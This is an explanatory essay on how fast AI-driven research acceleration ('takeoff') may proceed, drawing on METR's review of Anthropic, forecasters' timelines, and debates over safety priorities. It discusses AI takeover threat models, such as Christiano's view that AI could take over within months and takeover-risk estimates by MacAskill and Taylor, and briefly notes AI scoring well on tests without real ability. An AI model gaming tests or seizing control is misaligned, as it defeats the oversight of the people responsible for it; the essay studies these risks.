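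Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The redactions are a better reason to want another investigation, preferably at a different company, than to assume a higher number.

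Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

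### How much faster are the researchers?

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training, and AI is mainly speeding up the software. If software used to supply half of the progress, it now has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

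Under the square-root rule, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the speedup today is tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

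The two figures agree well, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had some doubts about even those figures. If the respondents were twice as productive, the same rule would make software progress 1.41 times as fast. If software supplied half of all progress, total progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast.

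Anthropic's staff used newer, unreleased models, so they may well have gained much more. But if their twelvefold figure measures speed rather than value, it is weaker support for Cotra's estimate than it seems.

### How much research can AI do alone?

Companies also count the research tasks AI completes without much help. Alan Chan and many co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, collect some of these figures in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

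If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR's estimate of a doubling is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still direct.

Chan and his co-authors note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the added labor could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. They also want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require regular reports on automation and the pace of progress. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on whatever each company chooses to measure and publish.

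According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its employees days. That report alone doesn't show how often the systems fail or how much of the company's research they do.

One has to be careful about projecting Anthropic's trend forward. Its two figures, 1% in March and 26% in August, fit several curves:

- A straight line reaches 100% in about November 2027.
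- An S-shaped curve, which speeds up and then levels off, reaches 99% in about April 2027.
- Steady exponential growth would have reached 100% in October 2026, which plainly didn't happen.

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed that decision-makers revise any plan that assumes a long wait for AGI once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. On Anthropic's measure, both the straight line and the S-shaped curve pass that threshold within nine months of August.

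### The case against an explosion

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI is helping to improve AI but thinks the feedback is far too weak to produce runaway progress. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a self-sustaining loop, each unit of improvement would lead to one more unit. On Naam's estimate, it would lead to roughly 0.1 to 0.2 more, which would then lead to another 0.01 to 0.04, and so on, for a total of only 1.11 to 1.25 units.

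Naam argues that as ideas get harder to find, keeping up the same pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argued in November that research is getting more expensive. If r were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take four times as much research as the last.

Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks after his essay, is evidence against that claim. His mistake was understandable, since Mowshowitz says that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with Anthropic's internal models.

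His argument about diminishing returns still stands, however. If a company suddenly gets ten times as much research labor, progress will speed up whether r is above or below 1. If r is below 1, the gain fades as the easier ideas run out, unless labor keeps growing faster than before. One year at double the usual pace could happen with r above or below 1. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout that year, so METR wasn't measuring the fixed-hardware loop that r describes. A few more years of data might show which it is, but a fast takeoff wouldn't leave time to collect them.

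#### Is AI research easy to measure?

Other critics doubt that success in the laboratory will lead to more general ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) replies to several of them, including a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign that it will soon take over office jobs. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks AI research is an exception because, like mathematics, it has many results that a computer can check.

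He therefore expects AI to get good at AI research first and then use that skill to remove its other weaknesses. He thinks systems that were good enough at research could make as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure. An AI can learn to score well on a test without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure, and people have to produce data and training tasks that prevent this. Patel answered that researchers already have measures of general progress that don't depend on a particular method. They can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

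On data, he cites a study he helped fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which ordinary AI researchers know how to do. If the study is right, AI wouldn't need experts in law or medicine to improve its own pre-training data.

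Patel's answer is persuasive about pre-training but less so about skills like running a long project, where results take months to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. METR's finding has the same limit because it concerns well-specified tasks. If AI improved only at such tasks, the unmeasured parts of research would stay hard to automate and slow down the rest.

### Forecasts after the METR report

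Before METR's report, the *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI was progressing more slowly than in their scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their expectations had moved only slightly, towards earlier dates.

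METR's report changed the forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. AI's contribution to research can be ahead of the scenario while benchmark progress is behind it, because the two are different quantities.

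The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this kind of AI would do better relying on it alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

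| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, if AI's current speedup is 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if Lifland and colleagues also assume a speedup of 1.2 in May. Several of the dates depend on Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so they are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly, may have made errors, and couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had failed.

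A lower estimate from METR would remove much of the surprise. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change in proportional terms, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With the 1.4 figure for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so 1.3 is at the top of his range. Whether his forecast was roughly right or badly wrong therefore depends on which models the estimate includes.

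Christiano was once the best-known proponent of a slow takeoff, but he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes his November interview with Patel. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

A takeover that soon would probably come before world output had doubled over any four-year period, so it would fail Christiano's 2018 test for a slow takeoff. But that date was offered as a possibility, not as the most likely one. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

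Forecasters have too few past results for us to know which of them to trust. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Planning for only one of these dates would be unwise. But an early date no longer depends on a breakthrough no one has yet seen, so it is now much harder to dismiss the possibility that takeoff will leave only months to solve alignment.

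### From AI research to the physical world

Almost all of this evidence concerns work done on computers. AI that doubles the speed of AI research hasn't yet doubled the speed of progress in batteries or medicine, and may not for some time, because experiments in those fields take time that more thinking can't eliminate.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which an AI makes discoveries by testing ideas one at a time. A more intelligent AI is better at picking ideas that will work, but each test takes it just as long. The simulation has a physical version and a digital version, and tests took a hundred times as long in the physical one. An AI that always picked the best available idea needed about 902 units of time to make every discovery in the physical version and 9.4 in the digital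 one.

Slow official approval also had a large effect. In the digital version, a superintelligent AI finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the steps needed approval. The simulation probably understates what a superintelligence could do, since a real one might run many experiments at once or design tests that each answered several questions.

For example, suppose developing a new battery takes ten rounds of work, each with eight weeks of thinking and four weeks of testing, for a total of 120 weeks. If AI reduces the thinking time to zero, the battery takes 40 weeks. If AI also chooses tests so well that three rounds are enough, it takes 12 weeks. That tenfold speedup would transform industry, but it is far smaller than the speedup some people expect from a fast takeoff, with centuries of progress in months. To go faster still, AI would have to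 replace most of the tests with accurate simulations, or run them in parallel, which would require building more laboratories first.

But factories and laboratories may not determine when people lose control. Luuk accepts that digital work largely escapes these limits and that an AI with enough knowledge and access could exploit weaknesses in existing systems. It is still unclear how much power a superintelligence could gain from existing computers, money and weapons before the physical economy changed much.

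## How much do views on takeoff explain disagreements about priorities?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether to work on alignment methods, campaign to halt AI development, strengthen governments, or build defenses. If they disagree mainly because they expect different takeoffs, better evidence about takeoff should bring them closer together. But they may have other reasons, in which case they could agree on every forecast and still have different priorities.

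### Why takeoff might explain a lot

Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argued that takeoff speed changes a safety researcher's job. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which AI is already very important before anyone builds AGI. Weaker systems then show many of the same alignment problems as AGI, and companies work on those problems for their own reasons. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who worry about extinction have to do most of the alignment research themselves.

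Researchers who expect a fast takeoff can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, as in any other field. Those who expect a slow takeoff also have to guess which problems companies will leave unsolved. Suppose alignment has ten parts and companies will solve seven of them anyway. A researcher who picks a part at random has a 30% chance of choosing one the companies won't solve, so a researcher who can tell which three those are is more than three times as useful.

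Shlegeris applied this to well-known alignment proposals, such as making AI systems debate each other or using current AI to help people evaluate the next system. He thought developers would obviously try simple versions of these without prompting. The people who proposed them had mainly worked out how far such methods could go. He also admitted that he had misunderstood colleagues who expected a slow takeoff, even after mostly coming to agree with their forecast, because he was still picturing a fast one.

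He defines takeoff by the years before AGI, whereas the term usually refers to the period after it. In 2026, AI is already a huge industry and the leading companies have their own alignment researchers, so his advice for a slow takeoff applies. It would still apply if AI later went from human level to superintelligence in three months.

Cotra makes a broader claim. A decade ago, people often disagreed about AI risk because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Today even many skeptics expect it within ten years, and she suspects they are calm because they think it will transform the physical world very slowly, if at all. She traces three disputes to this difference:

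- Whether the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on whether a few months' lead in AI puts its weapons centuries ahead.
- Extinction is easier to imagine if AI can soon design both a plague and tiny self-replicating computers that let it survive without people.
- Slowing AI down is more attractive if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200.

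The third dispute depends on both takeoff speed and whether rivals would also pause. If a six-month lead is worth centuries of progress, a pause is more valuable, but pausing alone is also more dangerous, so the same forecast can support either a pause or a race.

Cotra's claim is also easier to defend because she measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, which depends on how powerful AI becomes as well as how quickly it gets there. Someone who expects AI to improve rapidly and then plateau at modest capabilities would count as expecting no takeoff. Unsurprisingly, people who expect nearly unlimited technology within a few years worry more than people who don't.

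### Four groups compared

If views on takeoff determined priorities, we could predict which work a group favors from its takeoff forecast. The table compares four groups, using their publications and their members' comments. The last group wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a new research organization called STABL.

| Group | Speed | Number of powers | What to work on |
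|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Human-level AI probably leads quickly to superintelligence | Hardly matters, since one misaligned AI or several could take power from people | Political action to halt progress towards superintelligence |
| Redwood Research | Probably several years of near-human AI first | No forecast in Shlegeris's essay, which describes a large industry | Technical problems that industry will neglect, and safe use of near-human AI |
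| Forethought | A century of technological progress in a decade or less | Uncertain, but one country or a small group might dominate | Preparing institutions, making early agreements and preventing coups, alongside alignment |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | AI improves quickly, but society changes at the pace of people and organizations | Many actors, because capable models stay widely available | Resilience, institutional reform and measurement, with alignment as one defense among several |

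MIRI expects a fast takeoff partly because of how quickly AI improved at games. *The Problem* points out that within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. On the simplest reading of Shlegeris's argument, a group that expects a fast takeoff should concentrate on the technical problem. But MIRI recommends politics instead, and Redwood does technical work even though it expects a more gradual takeoff.

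Four groups are too few to prove much, and the table doesn't test Shlegeris's main point, which was about the choice of technical problems. But a group's view of takeoff speed isn't enough to predict whether it will favor research or politics.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) helps explain the fourth group's position. It sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and argues that too few people take both seriously. For example, some expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor et al. would also ask whether simulations or better regulation could make testing faster.

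Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" didn't mean unimportant. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues' interest in resilience depends at least as much on the number of actors as on speed. They expect many people to have very capable models, so they think aligning some models and restricting access to others won't be enough. Someone who expected equally gradual change, but thought one careful company would control all the best models, would have less reason to share their priorities.

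### When forecasts and plans come apart

Kapoor and colleagues themselves give an example of people who agree about takeoff but act differently. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles that usually delay technology. Yet the executives build more capable AI, while the critics try to slow its development. Commercial interest probably explains some of the difference, and so might disagreement about whether alignment can be solved in time.

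Byrnes and MIRI are a better test because both fear a fast takeoff and neither sells AI. Byrnes concentrates on technical research partly because he doubts that governance would achieve much, while MIRI recommends that governments halt progress towards superintelligence.

People can also reach similar priorities from opposite forecasts. Forethought wants to reform institutions because these may have little time to respond, while Kapoor and colleagues want reform partly because they think institutions will determine how quickly change comes. Both could support training civil servants to use AI well, though Forethought would consider it more urgent.

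Both sides also want to measure how much AI research can be automated, though they expect different answers. Chan and his co-authors at GovAI want companies to report on it because they take an intelligence explosion seriously. Kapoor and colleagues use a different model of AI progress from the one behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

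### What happened when skeptics and worriers compared forecasts

The most detailed evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

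The concerned group consisted of eleven specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The eleven skeptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

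The skeptics and the concerned participants hardly persuaded each other. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the skeptics' median estimate for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. These medians suggest that skeptics expected at least 350 years between the two events, and concerned participants at most about 22.

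This gap looks like a disagreement about takeoff, and it may explain much of the disagreement about risk. The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The two groups disagreed more about how soon AI would do such harm than about whether it eventually would. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of such harm before 2100 was 35%, while the skeptics' was 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%.

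However, answers to the question about replacing humans depended on more than AI's abilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people followed the advice of systems that represented their interests. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used because of cost or deliberate decisions, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Forecasts that seem to be about takeoff therefore partly reflect views about what society will allow.

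#### Would agreement on growth settle it?

Participants also estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2070. The median was 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the skeptics, and every skeptic's estimate was below the lowest in the concerned group. But even Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, so the question doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. It mostly separates people who expect some kind of takeoff from people who expect none.

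Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten expected the risk to rise, eight expected it to fall, and four expected no net effect. Some argued that enormous growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that it would mean dangerous AI was close. Even the concerned group was split, with five expecting more risk and six expecting less. Participants who agreed on a growth forecast could therefore still disagree about how much danger it implied.

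### Alignment, trust and values

Rosenberg and colleagues identified three other reasons for the disagreement. Participants differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. These correspond fairly closely to alignment, defense and institutions.

Alignment mattered much more to the concerned group than to the skeptics. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed by 2030 that a theoretical solution to alignment would work, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change their own estimate. Both thought such a solution had about a 5% chance. The concerned group also worried about war. A declared war between major powers that lasted at least a year would raise their median estimate to 40%.

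Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered this event said it wouldn't affect their estimates.

Takeoff forecasts may come from deeper attitudes. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often thought about what happened to large animals after humans arrived. A person's general outlook could produce both a forecast of slow takeoff and a preference for working on familiar problems. Takeoff views would then predict priorities without causing them, and changing someone's forecast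 might not change their priorities much.

#### Do they simply want different things?

Values seem to explain less, at least in public arguments about extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgments, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they became incompatible.

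7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk reached conflicting conclusions. Of the underlying disagreements, 40% were about claims of cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about value judgments. Forecasts made up only about 11% of the premises, so they caused far more than their share of the disagreements.

One comparison supports Cotra's explanation quite well. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AI's dangers are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and that four of their other disagreements followed from this one. But separately, they also disagreed about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and about whether humanity's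 past success with countermeasures carries over to AI.

Podcast guests don't represent everyone who works on AI safety, and the study's forecasts cover much more than takeoff. The study also examined arguments about risk rather than decisions about what to work on. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how long to delay new medicines to make it slightly less likely. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, partly because doing so can keep useful technology from people.

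The same podcast offers an example from the debate about jobs. Although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, Koçak and colleagues found that they disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether the harm would correct itself. They also disagreed about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action to help those it hurts.

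### Surveys of priorities

Surveys show what researchers want more of, but not whether their views on takeoff are the reason. For *Expert Survey*, a study of research priorities in AI safety and security, 53 experts rated 105 technical areas by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. Early warning and monitoring were rated especially highly. These would be useful in a slow takeoff, when there is time to respond, and in a fast one, when people need to notice the danger early.

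A February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for AI safety leaders came closer to addressing this question. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards spending less.

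This pattern fits the idea that people who expect less time focus on alignment, but the survey measured when respondents expected AGI, not how long they expected takeoff to last. Early AGI and fast takeoff often go together, so expected dates may be a partial proxy for expected takeoff speed. The correlation between expected AGI dates and estimates of existential risk was also weak, at −0.25, so dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

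The question was also about where extra resources should go, so someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger might still favor preventing coups, because fewer people work on that. Critics added that the organizers had invited many people with similar views and recommended essays on the danger of human takeovers. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

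There is even less evidence about polarity. In a LessWrong poll on which variables mattered most for AI strategy, readers first voted down the question of whether one organization or many would control transformative AI. Its proposer was surprised and guessed that voters might have been thinking of the alignment tax, which is worth reducing however many powers there are. The question then received strong votes in favor, so the proposer concluded that its importance was controversial.

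No study seems to have isolated the effect of takeoff views on priorities. Researchers could do so by asking people to divide a fixed budget, then to divide it again assuming takeoff will last three months or ten years. They would also need to ask about the number of powers, the difficulty of alignment and trust in institutions. If most people hardly changed their budgets, their views on takeoff would be a poor explanation for their choices.

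On present evidence, views on takeoff probably explain who considers AI an urgent danger better than they explain what those people decide to do about it. Skeptics and worriers in the forecasting study expected very different futures after AI reached roughly human level. Among people who already fear a rapid takeoff, disagreements about alignment and government seem to matter at least as much as disagreements about takeoff.

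### Is the explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

The economics writer Noah Smith has become increasingly skeptical that the AI safety debate should center on takeoff. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether to slow development to prevent this.

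He has a point about dangers that don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Criminals are already using cheap AI models to attack computer networks, and a government could use obedient AI to replace its soldiers after ten years of steady progress. People who see the explosion as the source of all danger could relax too much if it didn't happen. But takeoff speed affects which responses are possible, since treaties take years to negotiate.

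Skeptics about an explosion may also disagree less than they think with people who expect one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the skeptics but says their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, not whether AI will eventually automate research, surpass people or transform society. He also considers none of their arguments conclusive, so even skeptics should give heavy weight to the possibility of a rapid explosion in collective decisions.

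Williams adds that skeptical forecasters have been wrong about AI before. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This error is a reason for anyone relying on their forecasts to prepare for faster progress, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about takeoff.

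Some skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study already thought their own estimates were alarming. One said governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. A person with that view could move from expecting a slow takeoff to expecting a fast one without changing what they wanted governments to do. But the median skeptic put existential risk at only 0.12%, and someone who considers that low enough to ignore would have much more reason to change their priorities if their forecast changed.

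## How should effort be divided when the takeoff is uncertain?

People have to choose what to work on before they know how fast takeoff will be. The expected value of work aimed at one kind of takeoff is the probability of that takeoff times the difference the work would make in it. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.2 and a slow one has a probability of 0.8. Work that raises the chance of a safe transition by five percentage points in a fast takeoff, and does nothing in a slow one, raises the overall chance by one point. Work that adds one point only in a slow takeoff raises the overall chance by 0.8 of a point. Work on the less likely case can therefore be the better choice if it makes enough difference there.

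### Work where others will do little

In 2014, the researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety work done in advance matters most if takeoff is fast. They expected that a slow takeoff would make AI safety a public concern on the scale of climate change, which could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, so their work could be several times more useful. A fast takeoff would leave little time for any of this.

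They concluded that technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, even if they hope for a slow one. But people choosing a broader strategy should not assume that takeoff will be fast, because their choices may affect its speed.

The advice to technical researchers relies on diminishing returns. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. This is a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard the problem is. If it could take anywhere from 1 to 1,024 units of work, and the solution is equally likely to come in any of the ten doublings, the second unit adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, while the 101st adds only about 0.14.

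A little extra work is then worth the probability of the scenario divided by the amount of work others will do. That amount includes anything they do after takeoff begins, which is why it is much larger for a slow takeoff:

| Extra work aimed at | Probability | Units of other work | Value per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slow takeoff as a whole | 0.8 | 100 | 0.008 |
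| One neglected condition in a slow takeoff | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |

Extra work on the fast case is worth 25 times as much as extra work on the slow case as a whole. It remains worth more unless the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 1%.

But a slow takeoff has many necessary conditions, and the hundred units may be divided very unevenly among them. If most of the work goes to alignment and only two units go to preserving ordinary people's influence, work on influence is worth twice as much as work on the fast case. Someone should prefer the fast case only if they put its probability above one-third. If the probability is 0.2 for a fast takeoff and 0.8 for a slow one, the first two extra units should go to influence, bringing it to four. After that, influence should get four more units for every one aimed at a fast takeoff.

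The example may be wrong to assume that doubling the work on any condition raises the chance of a safe transition by the same amount. In the earlier lopsided case, where alignment is by far the weakest condition, improving alignment by one point adds 2.5 times as much to the overall chance as improving any condition by one point in the even case. If a fast takeoff resembles the lopsided case and a slow one resembles the even case, work on the neglected condition is worth only 0.8 times as much as work on the fast case, instead of twice as much.

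The example also ignores work that helps in both kinds of takeoff. Its ratios hold only for small additions of work. A whole extra unit would double the work on the fast case, so it would be worth about 17 times as much there as in the slow case as a whole, rather than 25 times.

A commenter asked whether Cotton-Barratt and Ord's conclusion depended on how hard alignment is. If a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, a little extra work on it may achieve nothing, while the same work might be decisive in a slow takeoff. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has a robust argument about how hard the problem is.

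Fast takeoff is less neglected as a scenario than it was in 2014, now that AI companies employ their own alignment researchers. This is another reason to look at which conditions still get little attention.

### When the choice affects the speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain, to illustrate their warning about strategy. They thought it would be hard to understand and control, so anyone who assumed a fast takeoff should oppose it. But such an opaque AI may also have trouble improving itself, so building it could make a fast takeoff less likely.

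Suppose a clearer design has a 0.5 chance of leading to a fast takeoff, and things go well with probability 0.2 if takeoff is fast and 0.46 if it is slow. The overall chance that things go well is then 0.33. With a neuromorphic design, those probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.4, but the chance of a fast takeoff also falls to 0.1, so the overall chance is 0.37. The neuromorphic design is the better choice here because it makes a slow takeoff more likely, even though it does worse in both kinds of takeoff.

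The reasoning is sound, but the example may be badly chosen, because Byrnes expects AI that learns like a brain to cause an extremely fast takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that publicity about self-improving AI would encourage people to build it. It is too late to prevent that. Several leading companies now explicitly aim to automate AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

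Slowing takeoff is useful only if a slow takeoff is safer. If the chance of success is 0.2 in a fast takeoff and 0.46 in a slow one, moving ten points of probability from fast to slow adds 2.6 points to the overall chance. But in the earlier pessimistic illustration, where the slow takeoff has only a 0.17 chance, the same shift subtracts 0.3 points. People who want to slow AI down should therefore care whether anyone is working on the extra conditions that a slow takeoff brings.

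### When does work have most leverage?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor ask a similar question about dates. They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They use "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

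They distinguish two ways to help. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk times the value of a future without a takeover. Improving that future, for example by preventing coups, is worth the improvement times the chance that AI doesn't take over.

To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, they each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above has gone well. Taylor's figure comes first, then MacAskill's:

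| If AI doesn't take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think and bargain well enough to act on them | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
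| Value of the future, where 1 is near the best possible | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the ranking. The two disagree greatly about how good the future will be, yet both put 2035 first. By their figures, cutting takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, have more influence.

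MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policy experts who can start immediately should focus on the 2027 scenario, because they may well achieve enough more there to justify it. They doubt that this holds for funders, who would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027. A slower transition might let funders pay for research by large numbers of human-level AIs, and their resources may also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

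For work on improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively favor the 2045 scenario, mainly because they think a takeover is less likely in it. They call the exercise a rough note and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

Their estimates are about when AI research becomes automated, so they don't directly show how to prepare for a fast or slow takeoff. But Forethought expects later automation to bring a slower takeoff, partly because AI will probably automate software research, the fastest feedback loop, before chip design and production.

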